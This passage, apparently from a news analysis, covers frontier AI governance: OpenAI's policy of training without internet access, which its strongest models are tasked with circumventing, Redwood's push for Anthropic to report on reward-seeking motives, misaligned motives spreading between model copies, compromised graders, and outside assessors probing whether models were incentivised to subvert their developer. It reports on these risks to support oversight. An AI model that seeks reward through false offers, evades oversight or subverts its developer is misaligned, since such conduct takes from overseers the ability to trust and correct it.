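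These guidelines cover only training and, as The Indian Express notes, don't extend to models in use, where strangers have the most opportunity to make false claims about reward. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now believes developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It has teams of its strongest models try to get around this restriction. The restriction should also keep most messages from outsiders from reaching a model during training, but not false documents already in its training data.

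Redwood has urged Anthropic to make reward-seeking and related motives central to its risk reports. Anthropic's report on Mythos and Opus 4.7 discussed misaligned motives spreading between copies of a model during deployment, which its earlier pilot report had not. Such spread matters for capture because one copy that believes a false offer could pass it on to the others.

Outside assessors may be better placed than the developers to find a compromised grader. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations, which can access source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Apollo will spend four months examining, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the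 arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This could seriously limit what Apollo reports if the only evidence that someone changed a grader is a colleague's recollection.
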